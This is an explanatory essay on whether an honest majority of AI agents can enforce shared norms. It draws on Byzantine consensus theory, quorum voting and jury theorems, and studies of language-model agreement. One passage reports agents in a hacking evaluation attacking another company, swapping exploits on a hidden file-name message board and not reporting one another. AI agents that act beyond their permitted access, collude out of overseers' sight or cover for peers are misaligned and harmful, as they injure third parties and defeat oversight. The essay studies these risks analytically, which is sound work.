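# Can a Majority of AI Agents Enforce Shared Norms Against Defectors?

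## The argument for enforcement by an honest majority

Enforcement by an honest majority is a proposal for keeping order among large numbers of artificial intelligence (AI) agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals and act on someone's behalf with little supervision. Some agents will break the rules, and the proposal is to have the rule-keeping majority detect, outvote and punish them, so that nobody has to guarantee that every agent behaves well. It draws on a branch of computer science that builds reliable systems from components that are not all reliable, and on economists' studies of groups that police themselves without courts.

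Suppose that 100 AI agents sell household goods on a shared online marketplace under one norm: make no false product claims. Ninety agents follow it, while the other ten advertise a kettle that boils in ten seconds or invent customer reviews. Any agent can report any other, all of them vote on the report, and a seller found guilty loses its listings. Such a marketplace is plausible. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes AIs, ordinary software and humans transacting in what is essentially a market, where an agent's reputation adds to its standing. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated marketing agents that work under a norm against deceptive product claims and can report one another.

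### Terms

A norm is a rule of conduct that a group expects its members to follow and may punish them for breaking. A defector is an agent that breaks the norm, whether because of different values, for gain, by mistake or on its owner's instructions. A sanction is a penalty that others impose for breaking the norm, such as lost reward, lost reputation or removal.

An honest agent follows the agreed rules even when it would benefit from breaking them. This can involve more than telling the truth. If the marketplace's rules require sellers to report cheats and vote according to the evidence, an honest seller does both. A rational agent follows the rules only while doing so serves its interests best. A Byzantine agent may behave in any way, including lying differently to different listeners. Good conduct alone does not show which kind an agent is. Of the ninety well-behaved sellers, thirty may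 be honest and sixty merely rational, and those sixty will start inventing reviews once detection becomes weak enough.

An honest agent can also be wrong. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026), a study of groups of language models, divides Byzantine agents into faulty ones, which follow the procedure but give wrong answers through error or limited ability, and adversarial ones, which ignore the procedure. It classes the faulty agents as honest and assumes that other agents cannot tell their mistakes from an adversarial agent's lies.

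An agent's voting weight is the number of votes it gets. A system can give each account one vote, or assign votes in proportion to computing power, money on deposit or reputation. This choice can reverse the outcome. Suppose 90 agents keep a norm and 10 defect. With one vote per account, the norm-keepers win 90 to 10. If votes are proportional to deposits and each defector has deposited ten times as much as each norm-keeper, the defectors win 100 to 90. The honest-majority assumption is that honest agents hold more than a stated share, usually a half or two thirds, of the votes or resources that count.

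### Where the assumption comes from

The assumption goes back to work on computers that must keep running when some of their parts fail. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) considered a set of processors that must agree on a value, such as the time, although an unknown few of them may report false values. Averaging the reported values does not work, because a faulty processor can send different values to different neighbours, which then compute different averages. The paper proved that several rounds of voting can also fail, even when the faulty processors are known to be a minority. Agreement requires more than two thirds of the processors to be sound, unless signatures stop the faulty ones from altering the messages they pass on. Lamport later recalled that, until then, people generally assumed three processors could tolerate one faulty one.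 *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) recast the problem as one about generals camped around a city, some of them traitors, which gave the Byzantine agent its name.

Bitcoin, the digital currency, extended the idea to participants whom nobody could list in advance. Nakamoto's *Bitcoin* (2008) proposed that the computers in a network, called nodes, keep a common record of payments in a chain of blocks. Adding a block takes a great deal of computation, and nodes treat the longest chain as the true one. Votes are weighted by computing power ("one-CPU-one-vote") because a vote for every internet address would favour anyone who could collect addresses. To take back a payment, a payer has to build a rival chain that overtakes the honest one. If the honest nodes find the next block with probability p and the attacker with probability q, an attacker z blocks behind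 ever catches up with probability (q/p)^z when p is larger than q, and with certainty otherwise. If the attacker has a tenth of the computing power, which is the defectors' share of the marketplace, a payee who waits for five further blocks has a risk below 0.1 percent of losing the payment. Against an attacker with 45 percent, the payee has to wait for 340 blocks for the same protection.

Both works concern agreement on a record, either of what value a processor holds or of which payment came first. Nakamoto's paper ends with a broader claim: "Any needed rules and incentives can be enforced with this consensus mechanism." This takes little further argument for Bitcoin's own rules, because any node can check by calculation whether a payment is valid, and honest nodes refuse an invalid one even from an attacker with more computing power than they have. The sellers in the marketplace can't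 check by calculation whether a kettle boils in ten seconds. They have to judge the claim and then act on their judgment, and the argument needs further premises for both.

The assumption attracts people who expect a world of many AI systems of mixed reliability. Making every AI safe is daunting, and a guarantee that survives a bad minority would require making only most of them safe. Sam Altman relied on this idea in 2015, when he and Elon Musk had just announced OpenAI. Asked whether open AI would empower a villain, Altman answered that most humans are good and contain the bad ones, and that in the same way "many, many AIs, will work to stop the occasional bad actors". *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, takes seriously the possibility that general intelligence will first appear in groups of coordinating agents rather than in one system,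 and proposes governing such groups through markets, reputation management and oversight. Ye and Steinhardt have a more practical reason for having agents supervise their peers. Monitoring each agent separately scales badly when many parties deploy agents in one place.

### The seven premises

Spelled out for the marketplace, the argument runs as follows.

1. Honest agents can agree on who broke the norm, though some agents lie. When a seller stands accused, the honest voters must reach one verdict while the defectors tell different stories to different voters.
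2. Honest agents do not all go wrong together. If all ninety run on the same underlying model, one kind of false claim may get past every one of them.
3. Votes track distinct agents. Ten defectors that open nine extra accounts each would cast 100 votes against 90.
4. A minority gains nothing by breaking the rules. This covers the rules for reporting and voting as well as the norm about product claims.
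5. No coalition or bribe turns the majority. In a simple vote the ten defectors need 41 of the other ninety.
6. Honest agents will report and punish, and their sanctions hit the right targets. A seller that spots a fake review has to spend effort on reporting it, and a false report must not remove an innocent competitor.
7. The majority has more power than the defectors and keeps it. A verdict achieves nothing against a seller that can ignore it.

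Conclusion: the norm is enforced.

These premises depend on one another. If cheating is profitable, contrary to premise 4, the merely rational sellers among the ninety will join in, and the cheats can use their profits to buy deposits, accounts or votes, which weakens premises 3, 5 and 7 too. Premises 2 and 5 both concern honest voters who end up voting the wrong way, but they need different remedies. Mixing sellers built on different models can guard against shared blind spots, but it doesn't necessarily make the sellers harder to bribe.

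The seven premises together are meant to be enough for the conclusion, but not all of them are necessary. For example, an operator that buys and tests every kettle doesn't need a vote, and a norm may survive because nobody has yet thought of a profitable way to break it. So if a premise is false, false claims won't necessarily spread, but an honest majority of 90 to 10 is no longer a reason to expect that they won't.

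### Who finds the argument promising

Economists of self-governance study how people trade and keep promises without a state to enforce their agreements. Their best-known cases include medieval merchants around the Mediterranean, cattle ranchers in rural California and diamond dealers in New York, who enforce agreements largely through reputation and by refusing to deal with people who break them. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies this approach to AI. In its basic model, an AI that cares nothing for human welfare wants zinc that humans own, and can buy it or steal it. The AI does best by stealing unpunished, next best by buying, and worst by stealing and being punished. If the humans would lose less by punishing theft than by tolerating it, their threat to punish is credible and the AI buys. Otherwise, the AI can foresee that they won't punish it,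 so it steals.

Applied to the marketplace, the model implies that the ten defectors would comply, even with unchanged motives, if their opponents had enough to gain from punishing them. But Thompson treats the humans as a single party. Suppose that a false claim costs the ninety other sellers a dollar each in lost sales, and that reporting it costs the reporter five dollars. The sellers as a group would gain from a report, but no single seller would gain enough to cover the five dollars.

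Thompson then considers an AI too strong for any government to punish, and finds three other restraints on it. Humans may move their production to a rival AI. An AI without rivals may spare people whose output it wants to tax later. And humans may produce only enough to live on until the AI pays in advance. The first restraint works only if the AI is patient enough. Let S be the AI's gain from taking everything at once, T its gain per period from taking a moderate cut, s its gain per period after its victims have left, and δ (between 0 and 1) the weight it gives to the next period relative to the present one. The AI settles for the moderate cut when δ(S − s) ≥ S − T. With S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2, δ must be at least one half. Even then the AI steals in every period, just less. Only payment in advance brings back real trade, and it works because there is next to nothing to steal. The economics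 of life without a state thus gives some reason to think that a powerful defector will stop short of ruining its victims, but much less reason to think that it will keep the norm.

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, developed a theory with Barry Weingast that a group has a stable order when its members agree on which acts are punishable and when ordinary members, not only officials, take on the burden of punishing. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute applies the theory to AI agents, including one that chooses suppliers for a large retailer. The essay argues that such an agent needs *normative competence*, which is the ability to detect social sanctions, work out which behaviour drew them, and adjust its own behaviour. The agent should also help with enforcement, for example by refusing to do business with a firm that flouts the law. Otherwise, as AI agents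 replace human trading partners, everyone who deals with them will have less reason to comply.

A competent agent is not necessarily honest. The essay defines *normative compliance* separately, as keeping to the community's classifications even where a violation would probably go unpunished, and measures it by the number of punishable acts an agent commits beyond what the group's settled pattern of behaviour would produce. An agent with competence but no compliance is a rational agent that advertises truthfully only where somebody checks. The theory has the advantage of assuming only that agents pursue their own interests, with no built-in goodwill. However, its stable order is an equilibrium in which no agent can do better by changing its own behaviour while the others keep to theirs, so ten sellers that change their behaviour together may still come out ahead.

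The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider a larger scale in a draft on whether one superintelligent AI or several will shape the future. They suppose that each new system has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single system defeats the rest, it has a 10 percent chance of being on humanity's side. If a large population survives, about a tenth of it will take humanity's side, and that may be enough, either as a critical mass or within coalitions like those through which small states gain influence. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein judge the second outcome safer on balance, though they grant that humans could die as bystanders in a long conflict between AIs. Unlike the honest agents in the marketplace, the friendly AIs here are a minority. They cannot outvote the others, so the case for many competing AIs rests on bargaining power and lends little support to premise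 7.

### Who doubts it

In *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), the blogger Scott Alexander quoted Altman's answer and disputed it. He argued that the idea of good AIs stopping bad ones assumes people can control the AIs they build. If they can't, there may be no well-behaved majority. Alexander also thought that AI might go from well below human ability to far above it very quickly, in which case giving everyone an AI would do little good because there would be no time to respond. He added that publishing the technology lets the least careful developer set the pace. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Eric Drexler disagree about premise 5. Yudkowsky expects highly capable AIs to combine with one another, while Drexler thinks developers can prevent it.

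More recent doubts are based on incidents. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes how a group of OpenAI agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. The agents learned exploits from one another on a hidden message board made of file names in a compromised package manager. One reasoned that it should carry on because its peers were doing the same. Anderson knows of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others, and concludes more generally that a group may lack the safety properties of its members.

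This counts against premises 2 and 6, but it is hard to say how strongly. An agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the agents on it probably resembled the ten sellers more than the ninety. OpenAI had also switched off its monitoring for these evaluations and was using models with weakened refusals.

### Whether the norm is good

A majority's ability to enforce a norm does not show that the norm deserves enforcement. If the ninety sellers instead adopted a norm against undercutting an agreed price, they could report, vote and remove exactly as before, but they would be running a cartel, and the ten defectors would be the sellers serving the customer. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) models a group's order as a label marking each act as punishable or not, plus a penalty for agents that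 take the punishable ones. The penalty applies whatever the reason for the label. The title of a 1992 paper by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, cited in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018), states that punishment allows the evolution of cooperation "(or anything else)".

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay proposes new bodies, called Model Specification Institutions, to decide what counts as acceptable conduct for AI agents. They would bring together citizen assemblies, expert panels or juries, and democratic procedures rather than AI developers would determine who sits on them. An agent unsure about a product claim or a price agreement could query their rulings before acting.

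## Agreeing on who broke the norm when some agents lie

Premise 1 requires the honest sellers to reach one verdict on an accused seller, whatever the defectors tell them. If half of them convict and stop dealing with the accused while the other half acquit and carry on, the penalty loses much of its force, and each half may think that the other is flouting a verdict. Computer scientists call this task consensus, or Byzantine agreement when some participants may lie. It has three requirements:

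- Agreement: no two honest agents reach different verdicts.
- Validity: if all the honest agents start with the same opinion, that opinion becomes the verdict.
- Termination: every honest agent reaches a verdict in the end.

Without validity, the task would be trivial, because a rule of acquitting everyone satisfies both agreement and termination. Agreement is a safety property, which requires that the group never reach conflicting decisions. Termination is a liveness property, which requires that the group eventually reach a decision. A jury that never votes has safety without liveness, since it never reaches conflicting decisions but also never reaches a decision.

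### One liar among three

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, have to settle a case, and one of them may be lying. A has tested the kettle and tells B and C either "guilty" or "innocent". B and C then tell each other what A said. If B and C are both honest, they must reach the same verdict. If A is honest, every honest listener must accept A's report.

Suppose A tells B "guilty", but C tells B that A said "innocent". If C is lying and A honestly said "guilty" to both, B must convict, because A is honest. B would receive the same messages if A were lying and had said "guilty" to B and "innocent" to C, so B has to convict in that case too. In that second case, C has heard "innocent" from A, while B reports that A said "guilty". As far as C can tell, A may be honest and B the liar, so C has to acquit. B and C therefore reach opposite verdicts, even though both are honest.

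Lamport and colleagues, who told this story with a commander and two lieutenants, advised readers to be very suspicious of such informal reasoning, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. Pease and colleagues had already proved that B and C could not find the liar even if they talked for an infinite number of rounds. Their proof covers chains of reports about reports ("C told me that B told C that A said guilty") of any length, because the liar can keep both stories consistent at every level.

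The result carries over to larger groups. Suppose some method let 99 agents cope with 33 liars among them. A, B and C could then each simulate 33 of those agents and adopt the verdict their simulated agents reach. A single liar among the three would control only 33 of the 99, which the method can withstand, so the two honest parties would agree. But three parties can't cope with one liar, so no such method exists. In general, n agents can tolerate f liars only if n is at least 3f + 1. Lamport and colleagues showed that the same limit holds for approximate agreement, such as when generals only need to attack within ten minutes of one another.

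The condition n ≥ 3f + 1 is also sufficient. For example, adding a fourth agent, D, lets the group tolerate one liar. A reports to B, C and D, each of them passes the report on to the other two, and each goes with the majority of the three reports it holds. If A is honest and D lies, B and C each hold two true reports and one false one, so both reach the correct verdict. If A is the liar, B, C and D are all honest and hold the same three reports, so they reach the same verdict, though it may be wrong.

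With up to f liars, the agents have to relay reports of reports through f + 1 rounds. Lamport and colleagues' protocol for this requires too many messages to be practical for large groups. With 100 agents and up to 33 liars, spreading a single agent's report would take more than 10^65 messages. Later protocols need far fewer, so the number of messages is no longer the main obstacle. But all of these protocols assume that honest agents can reach one another. If every route between two honest agents runs through liars, no voting rule can ensure that they agree.

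### What signatures and deadlines change

The liar in the group of three succeeded because B could not check what A had told C. With digital signatures, B and C can forward each other the statements they received from A, and both then hold two contradictory statements that only A could have signed. They know that A lied, and they can apply the same fallback rule, such as acquittal. Some systems also use the contradictory statements as proof of misconduct and fine the liar. With signatures and f + 1 rounds of relaying, all honest agents end up with the same version of a sender's report, however many liars there are.

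Even with signatures, honest agents still need a majority, because a verdict depends on the opinions of many senders. Suppose that 50 honest agents think a seller guilty, while 50 liars vote "innocent" and otherwise follow the protocol. The record of messages would look the same if the 50 acquitters were honest and the 50 accusers were lying. Validity requires a conviction if the accusers are honest and an acquittal if the acquitters are, but no protocol can distinguish the two cases. With 51 honest agents who agree, counting the signed votes gives the right result. Lamport's later note on the paper by Pease and colleagues accordingly puts the requirement with signatures at 2f + 1 agents for f liars.

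All of this relies on deadlines. An agent that has heard nothing by a certain time must be able to treat the sender as silent and move on. *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) proves that without deadlines, no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if even one agent may stop without warning. This holds even when no agent lies and every message eventually arrives. Messages can take any length of time, so an agent that seems to have stopped may only be slow.

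Their proof first shows that from some starting position, either verdict is still possible, depending on the order in which messages arrive. It then shows that from any such open position, the messages can arrive in an order that leaves the question open a little longer, without any message getting lost. Repeating the second step forever gives a group that never decides. This takes very unlucky timing, and Fischer and colleagues stressed that such problems can still have practical solutions. Agents can make random choices, so that they decide with probability 1, or designers can make milder assumptions about timing. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1984), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, studied networks where delays have a limit but the agents don't know it, or where the limit holds only from some unknown moment on.

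In such networks the one-third limit applies again, even when agents sign their messages. Suppose there are 99 agents: 33 liars, 33 honest agents in Europe who think the seller is guilty, and 33 honest agents in Asia who think the seller is innocent. A slow link delays all messages between Europe and Asia. The Europeans hear from one another and from the liars, who sign "guilty". They can't wait for the other 33, because those might be liars who will never answer, so they convict. The liars also sign "innocent" for the Asians, who acquit for the same reason. The contradictory signatures expose the liars once the link recovers, but by then both verdicts are final.

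| Conditions | Liars that 100 agents can tolerate |
|---|---|
| Deadlines, no signatures | 33 |
| Deadlines and signatures, passing on one sender's report | any number |
| Deadlines and signatures, a verdict that respects honest opinion | 49 |
| Signatures, delays with an unknown limit | 33 |
| No limit on delays, no random choices | none, if a decision must be certain |

Whether a marketplace can tolerate 49 liars or only 33 therefore depends partly on its network. If one company hosts all the sellers, it may be able to guarantee message delivery within a minute. Agents that run on many companies' servers can't count on this, particularly if defectors can flood the network. The signatures also require a fixed list of who may sign, which forged identities would undermine.

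### Counting votes among 100 agents

Most practical protocols use a quorum, the number of matching votes needed before a decision counts. For 100 agents with up to 33 liars, the quorum is 67. If 67 agents voted to convict and 67 to acquit, that would make 134 votes from 100 agents, so at least 34 agents would have voted both ways. At most 33 agents are liars, so at least one of those 34 would have to be honest, but honest agents don't vote both ways. Two conflicting verdicts are therefore impossible. Pease and colleagues used the same step in 1980 for n agents with up to f faulty ones, when they required sets of more than (n + f)/2 agents so that any two sets would share a nonfaulty agent.

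The quorum of 67 also preserves liveness. If all 33 liars stay silent, the 67 honest agents can still reach the quorum by themselves, but if one more agent stays silent, only 66 are left and the group can't decide anything.

Among 100 agents, raising the quorum makes conflicting verdicts harder to produce but decisions easier to block. With a quorum of 51, it takes 50 silent agents to block a decision, but two quorums may share as few as two members, so two liars who vote both ways could produce both a conviction and an acquittal. With a quorum of 80, it takes 60 liars to produce conflicting verdicts, but 21 silent agents can block any decision. Only a quorum of 67 protects against both problems when there are 33 liars.

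The marketplace with ten defectors is well inside these limits. Its 90 honest sellers can reach the required 67 votes even if 23 of them are busy or undecided. If 24 of them fail to vote and the ten defectors also abstain, there is no verdict. With 34 defectors, the 66 honest sellers are still a clear majority, but the defectors can block every decision by not voting. So where delays are unpredictable, a bare majority isn't enough for premise 1.

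A large enough minority of defectors can stall a verdict by staying silent, and this helps them because an accused seller normally keeps its listings until one is reached. The marketplace could instead suspend any accused seller until the others decide. But then the same minority could accuse an honest competitor and keep it suspended for as long as they liked by staying silent.

Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, a protocol that Castro and Liskov published in 1999, uses a quorum to settle on a verdict. In a group of 100 agents, a leader proposes a verdict, and the agents tell one another which proposal they received. Once an agent knows that 67 of them have the same one, it announces that it is ready to commit. After 67 such announcements, the verdict is final. This takes about 20,000 messages when the leader works correctly. A dishonest leader can't get two different proposals accepted,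 and if the leader stalls, the agents replace it. Late messages may delay the verdict, but they won't lead the agents to contradict one another.

### A common verdict may be false

None of these theorems implies that the verdict is true. Lamport and colleagues noted that if a faulty sensor supplies a meaningless value to a computer system, a solution to their problem can only "guarantee that all processors use the same input value". They recommended several separate sensors, such as extra radars in a missile defence system, and a protocol to ensure that all processors use the same set of readings. In the marketplace, another seller could provide a separate reading by buying the kettle and timing it.

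Validity helps only when the honest agents already agree. If they start out divided, either verdict satisfies the definition. Lamport and colleagues did not see this as a problem, because a few traitors can tip a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, "in which case neither decision could be called bad". That may be fair for a choice between attack and retreat, but whether a seller lied is a question of fact, so one verdict is wrong however evenly the agents are split. Suppose the accused seller is innocent, and 48 honest sellers think so while 42 have been fooled by a forged invoice. Under simple majority rule, ten defectors can turn a 48 to 42 acquittal into a 52 to 48 conviction.

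The honest agents also don't necessarily learn who lied to them. Pease and colleagues noted that their method need not reveal which processors are faulty. It only stops the faulty ones from dividing the rest. In the marketplace, the honest voters may convict the seller of the kettle without learning which other voters covered for it, even though false voting also breaks the rules.

### Can language models reach agreement?

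The theorems apply to agents that follow a protocol exactly, and a language model with a written instruction to reach agreement may not. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested this with a game. Each honest agent starts with a whole number between 0 and 50. Each round, every agent announces a number and a short justification to all the others, then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if all honest agents then hold the same number and at least one of them started with it. No honest agent cares which number wins, so the task should be much easier than judging an accused seller. If nobody lies, a rule such as "adopt the lowest number announced" would settle it after one exchange.

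The agents ran on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. In 600 games without liars, they succeeded 41.6 percent of the time, with a rate of 67.4 percent for the larger model and 15.8 percent for the smaller one. The success rate fell from 46.6 percent in groups of four to 33.3 percent in groups of sixteen. The larger model succeeded in 75.4 percent of games when its instructions did not mention liars, but in only 59.1 percent when they included a warning that there might be some, although there were none.

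Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four liars to eight honest agents using the larger model. Even one liar made the success rate collapse. Most failures were failures of liveness, meaning that the groups ran out of time before agreeing, and they rarely settled on a bad number. The liars couldn't use their most powerful tactic, telling different agents different things, because the simulator sent every message to all agents. The experiment tried only one kind of liar and one family of models, but the agents' outright failure to agree even without liars is a poor starting point for premise 1.

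More capable models are better at reaching agreement. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026) compares seven models. The open models reached agreement only when they could message the whole group or when a majority already held the same position, and they agreed less often than people do. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol reached agreement by messaging only its neighbours, because its messages included more information about what its other neighbours were doing. It also reached agreement when the agents could not send messages, because it easily gave up its own position and followed the majority.

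Failure to agree on an arbitrary number therefore looks like a weakness of small models rather than a lasting property of language models. Following the majority helps in a coordination game, but it can do harm when agents vote on who broke a norm. A voter who copies the others adds no evidence, and a few false votes cast early may sway many honest voters. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), a study of models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, found that groups of some models came to agree confidently on false claims. It advises designers not to treat agreement as a sign of correctness.

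### Letting ordinary code run the protocol

The language models in these experiments ran the protocol themselves, but ordinary software can sign, send and count the votes instead, and consult a model only for its opinion on the accused seller. Such software can follow a protocol exactly, so the theorems apply again.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tested a partial version of this. They ran a similar number game with 15 honest agents using Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, and found that the agents often failed with far fewer liars than they should tolerate in theory. They then added a filter, written in ordinary code, that allows for up to f liars by discarding the f highest and f lowest numbers before passing the rest to the model. With two liars, the filter raised success from one game in ten to ten in ten, and with four liars, from three in ten to ten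 in ten. Giving the unfiltered agents 30 rounds instead of 10 brought no consistent improvement. The filter also worked when it allowed for six liars and there were fewer, which is useful because a defender will seldom know the exact number.

The filter kept working even beyond the one-third limit, but these liars were easy to filter out. They had not been told about the filter, and they pushed towards the ends of the range, which it removes. Anand and Pappas point out that a cleverer liar could get past it by choosing numbers inside the honest range. The method also needs answers that can be put in order, so it doesn't work for a vote between "guilty" and "innocent", which has no extremes to remove.

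deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose using this division of labour much more widely. An operator would run 3f + 1 models on the same input to tolerate f faulty ones, and software would carry out an action only after at least 2f + 1 of them agreed on it. To tolerate a single fault, the operator would need four models and about four times the computing power. The models should differ in design and training, since copies may share a flaw. As a precedent, deVadoss and Artzt cite the Space Shuttle, whose four main flight computers could vote out one that disagreed, with a fifth running independently written software as a backup.

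This suits a spacecraft better than a marketplace, because a single operator chooses all the members and can replace one that misbehaves. Their example of a self-driving car also illustrates a danger of voting. Four of the car's five modules identify an object on the road as a plastic bag, the fifth identifies it as a person, and the car drives on. The vote prevents a needless stop if the fifth module is faulty, but it overrules the only correct report if that module alone has a clear view. deVadoss and Artzt suggest that designers could let fewer votes trigger an alarm, though this would cause more false alarms. They also concede that modules with a shared bias or a flawed objective could "consistently agree on a bad decision".

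The software itself may have bugs, but AI can help with this. Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026), in *The End of Consensus Research?*, built a system in which an AI agent designed and implemented a new consensus protocol in about 24 hours, at an estimated cost of $199, and wrote a computer-checkable proof of its safety. On tests with many updates, the protocol was 12 percent faster on average than the best existing alternative. The system also found four unreported safety flaws in existing protocols, which suggests that expert design alone does not guarantee safety. However, the new protocol is designed for machines that crash, not machines that lie, and the proofs do not cover liveness, meaning whether the protocol keeps making progress. An ordinary coding agent that Burgelin and colleagues tried first produced several versions that stopped working even though a majority of the machines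 were still running.

Even with perfect software, the models still have to judge, and how well they do so seems to depend on whether they can check the answer themselves. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* introduces Self-Anchored Consensus, in which each agent scores the answers it receives, discards some of those that score below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. A rival method relies on the confidence that each sender reports, so a liar can exploit it by claiming to be certain. In one test, four honest agents running on GPT-5.6-sol faced three adversaries on math competition problems. After six rounds, most of the honest agents had the right answer to 93.3 percent of the problems with Self-Anchored Consensus, compared with 10 percent with the rival method.

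Three adversaries among seven agents is more than the one-third limit allows, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because the test measured how often the honest agents were right and didn't require them to reach a single binding decision. The honest agents could also recognise a bad answer by working through the problem, whereas a seller who has never seen the kettle has no comparable way to check the claim. All four had solved every problem before they exchanged any messages, so the discussion slightly lowered their accuracy, and the method helped only by limiting that loss. The adversaries used a single trick, presenting a weaker model's answers as certain.

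*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) gives a better idea of what happens when judges are unsure. In Jo and Park's system, some agents write answers and others grade them on five criteria, such as logical consistency. The software combines the grades using a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the grades, so a few absurd grades can't move the result far. Jo and Park assume an honest majority, signatures and a known limit on delays. Their system answered 71 of 100 exam questions correctly, compared with 64 and 50 for simulated versions of two voting methods that accept a leader's answer once enough agents approve it.

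The honest grading was unreliable. In the example Jo and Park print, eight honest graders, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3, gave the same wrong answer anywhere from 17 to 94 points out of 100. Another wrong answer ranked fourth out of ten, ahead of two correct ones. Jo and Park then added dishonest graders, who gave full marks to a dishonest answer and none to the honest ones. The system still chose a correct answer with up to six dishonest graders, but with seven it chose the dishonest answer, even though the eight honest graders were still in the majority. This failure is consistent with their theory, which assumes at most six dishonest graders in a group of that size. They also warn that widely scattered honest grades make the median easier to manipulate, because dishonest graders can all give the same grade. The dishonest answer was easy to spot because it contained advertisements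 and altered numbers.

Software also needs a question with a fixed set of answers. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) notes that teams of models communicate in ordinary language, which is ambiguous, and that their failures can be errors of meaning rather than crashes. A program can easily count votes on whether a kettle boils in ten seconds, but for a vote on whether "our fastest kettle ever" is deceptive, someone first has to word the charge, and honest voters may read it differently. If the ten defectors vote to acquit a guilty seller, the vote falls short of a quorum of 67 when 24 of the ninety honest sellers also fail to convict because they misread the charge or misjudge the evidence. That many mistakes would be very unlikely if each honest seller erred one time in ten, independently of the others, but much more likely if one misleading photograph could fool them all.

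## Whether honest agents fail independently

If each of the ninety honest sellers misjudged one case in ten, independently of the others, 24 or more would misjudge the same case only about six times in a million. If the mistakes came from a flaw in a model that all ninety run on, they would all misjudge the same case one time in ten. Engineers call these correlated failures, and Premise 2 rules them out. They may occur because honest sellers share a blind spot and vote wrongly in good faith, or because sellers counted as honest start to defect together.

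### When agents share a model

A fault threshold limits how many agents may fail, so it gives little protection against a single cause that makes many of them fail at once. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 10 percent chance of defecting, and the group can tolerate 33 defectors. On average, ten agents will defect. If agents defect independently, the probability of 34 or more defectors is below one in a billion.

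Suppose that the 100 agents are copies of four models, 25 of each, and that when a model defects, all its copies do. Each model still has a 10 percent chance of defecting, independently of the other three. The group can tolerate the 25 defectors that one model produces, but not the 50 that two produce. The probability that at least two of the four defect is 1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or 5.2 percent. The average number of defectors is still ten, and each agent is as reliable as before, but the risk to the group is more than 50 million times higher.

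| Number of models | Agents per model | Defecting models needed to exceed the limit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 50 | 1 | 19% |
| 4 | 25 | 2 | 5.2% |
| 10 | 10 | 4 | 1.3% |
| 20 | 5 | 7 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 34 | below one in a billion |

A group that runs on two models is more likely to exceed the limit than a group that runs on one, because either model can push it over alone. But if a group's only model defects, every agent defects and none is left to resist. Variety lowers the risk only when no model supplies more than a third of the votes. If one model runs 34 of the 100 agents, the risk can't fall below 10 percent, however varied the other 66 are. Owners choose models for price and quality rather than to balance the vote, so a popular model could easily supply more than a third of the votes.

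### Condorcet's jury theorem

A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 shows how many fallible voters can make a reliable group. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its assumptions: the voters choose between two options by majority, they are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and they vote independently. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the number of voters increases (for odd numbers). If each voter is right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. For p = 0.6 this is 65 percent, and for 101 such voters it is about 98 percent. If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority less reliable. With p = 0.4, a majority of 101 is right about 2 percent of the time.

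Independence fails when the voters' mistakes have a common cause. Suppose the sellers judge claims by looking at product photographs. Nine photographs in ten are ordinary, and each seller judges them correctly 95 percent of the time. The tenth is misleading, and each seller judges it correctly only 30 percent of the time. A single seller is therefore right in 88.5 percent of cases. A majority vote among thousands of sellers is right about nearly every ordinary photograph and wrong about nearly every misleading one, so it is right in about 90 percent of cases, only 1.5 percentage points more than a single seller. *Odds Law* (2026) proves in general that, as the group grows, the probability of a wrong majority approaches the probability of meeting a case that each voter is more likely than not to get wrong.

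*Odds Law* also gives a formula for how many independent voters would have a vote share that fluctuates as much as a correlated group's. For n voters with a correlation of γ between them, this effective number is n / (1 + (n − 1)γ). At a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number is about nine for the ninety honest sellers and would be about ten for a thousand.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence premise "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. In *Jury Theorems* (2016) they argue that voters' independence and competence are in basic tension. In the photograph example, sellers looking at the same misleading photograph may well make independent errors, but they are not competent, because each is more likely to be wrong than right. Averaged over all photographs, the sellers are competent,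 but their errors are correlated because they are looking at the same photograph.

### How similar are different models' mistakes?

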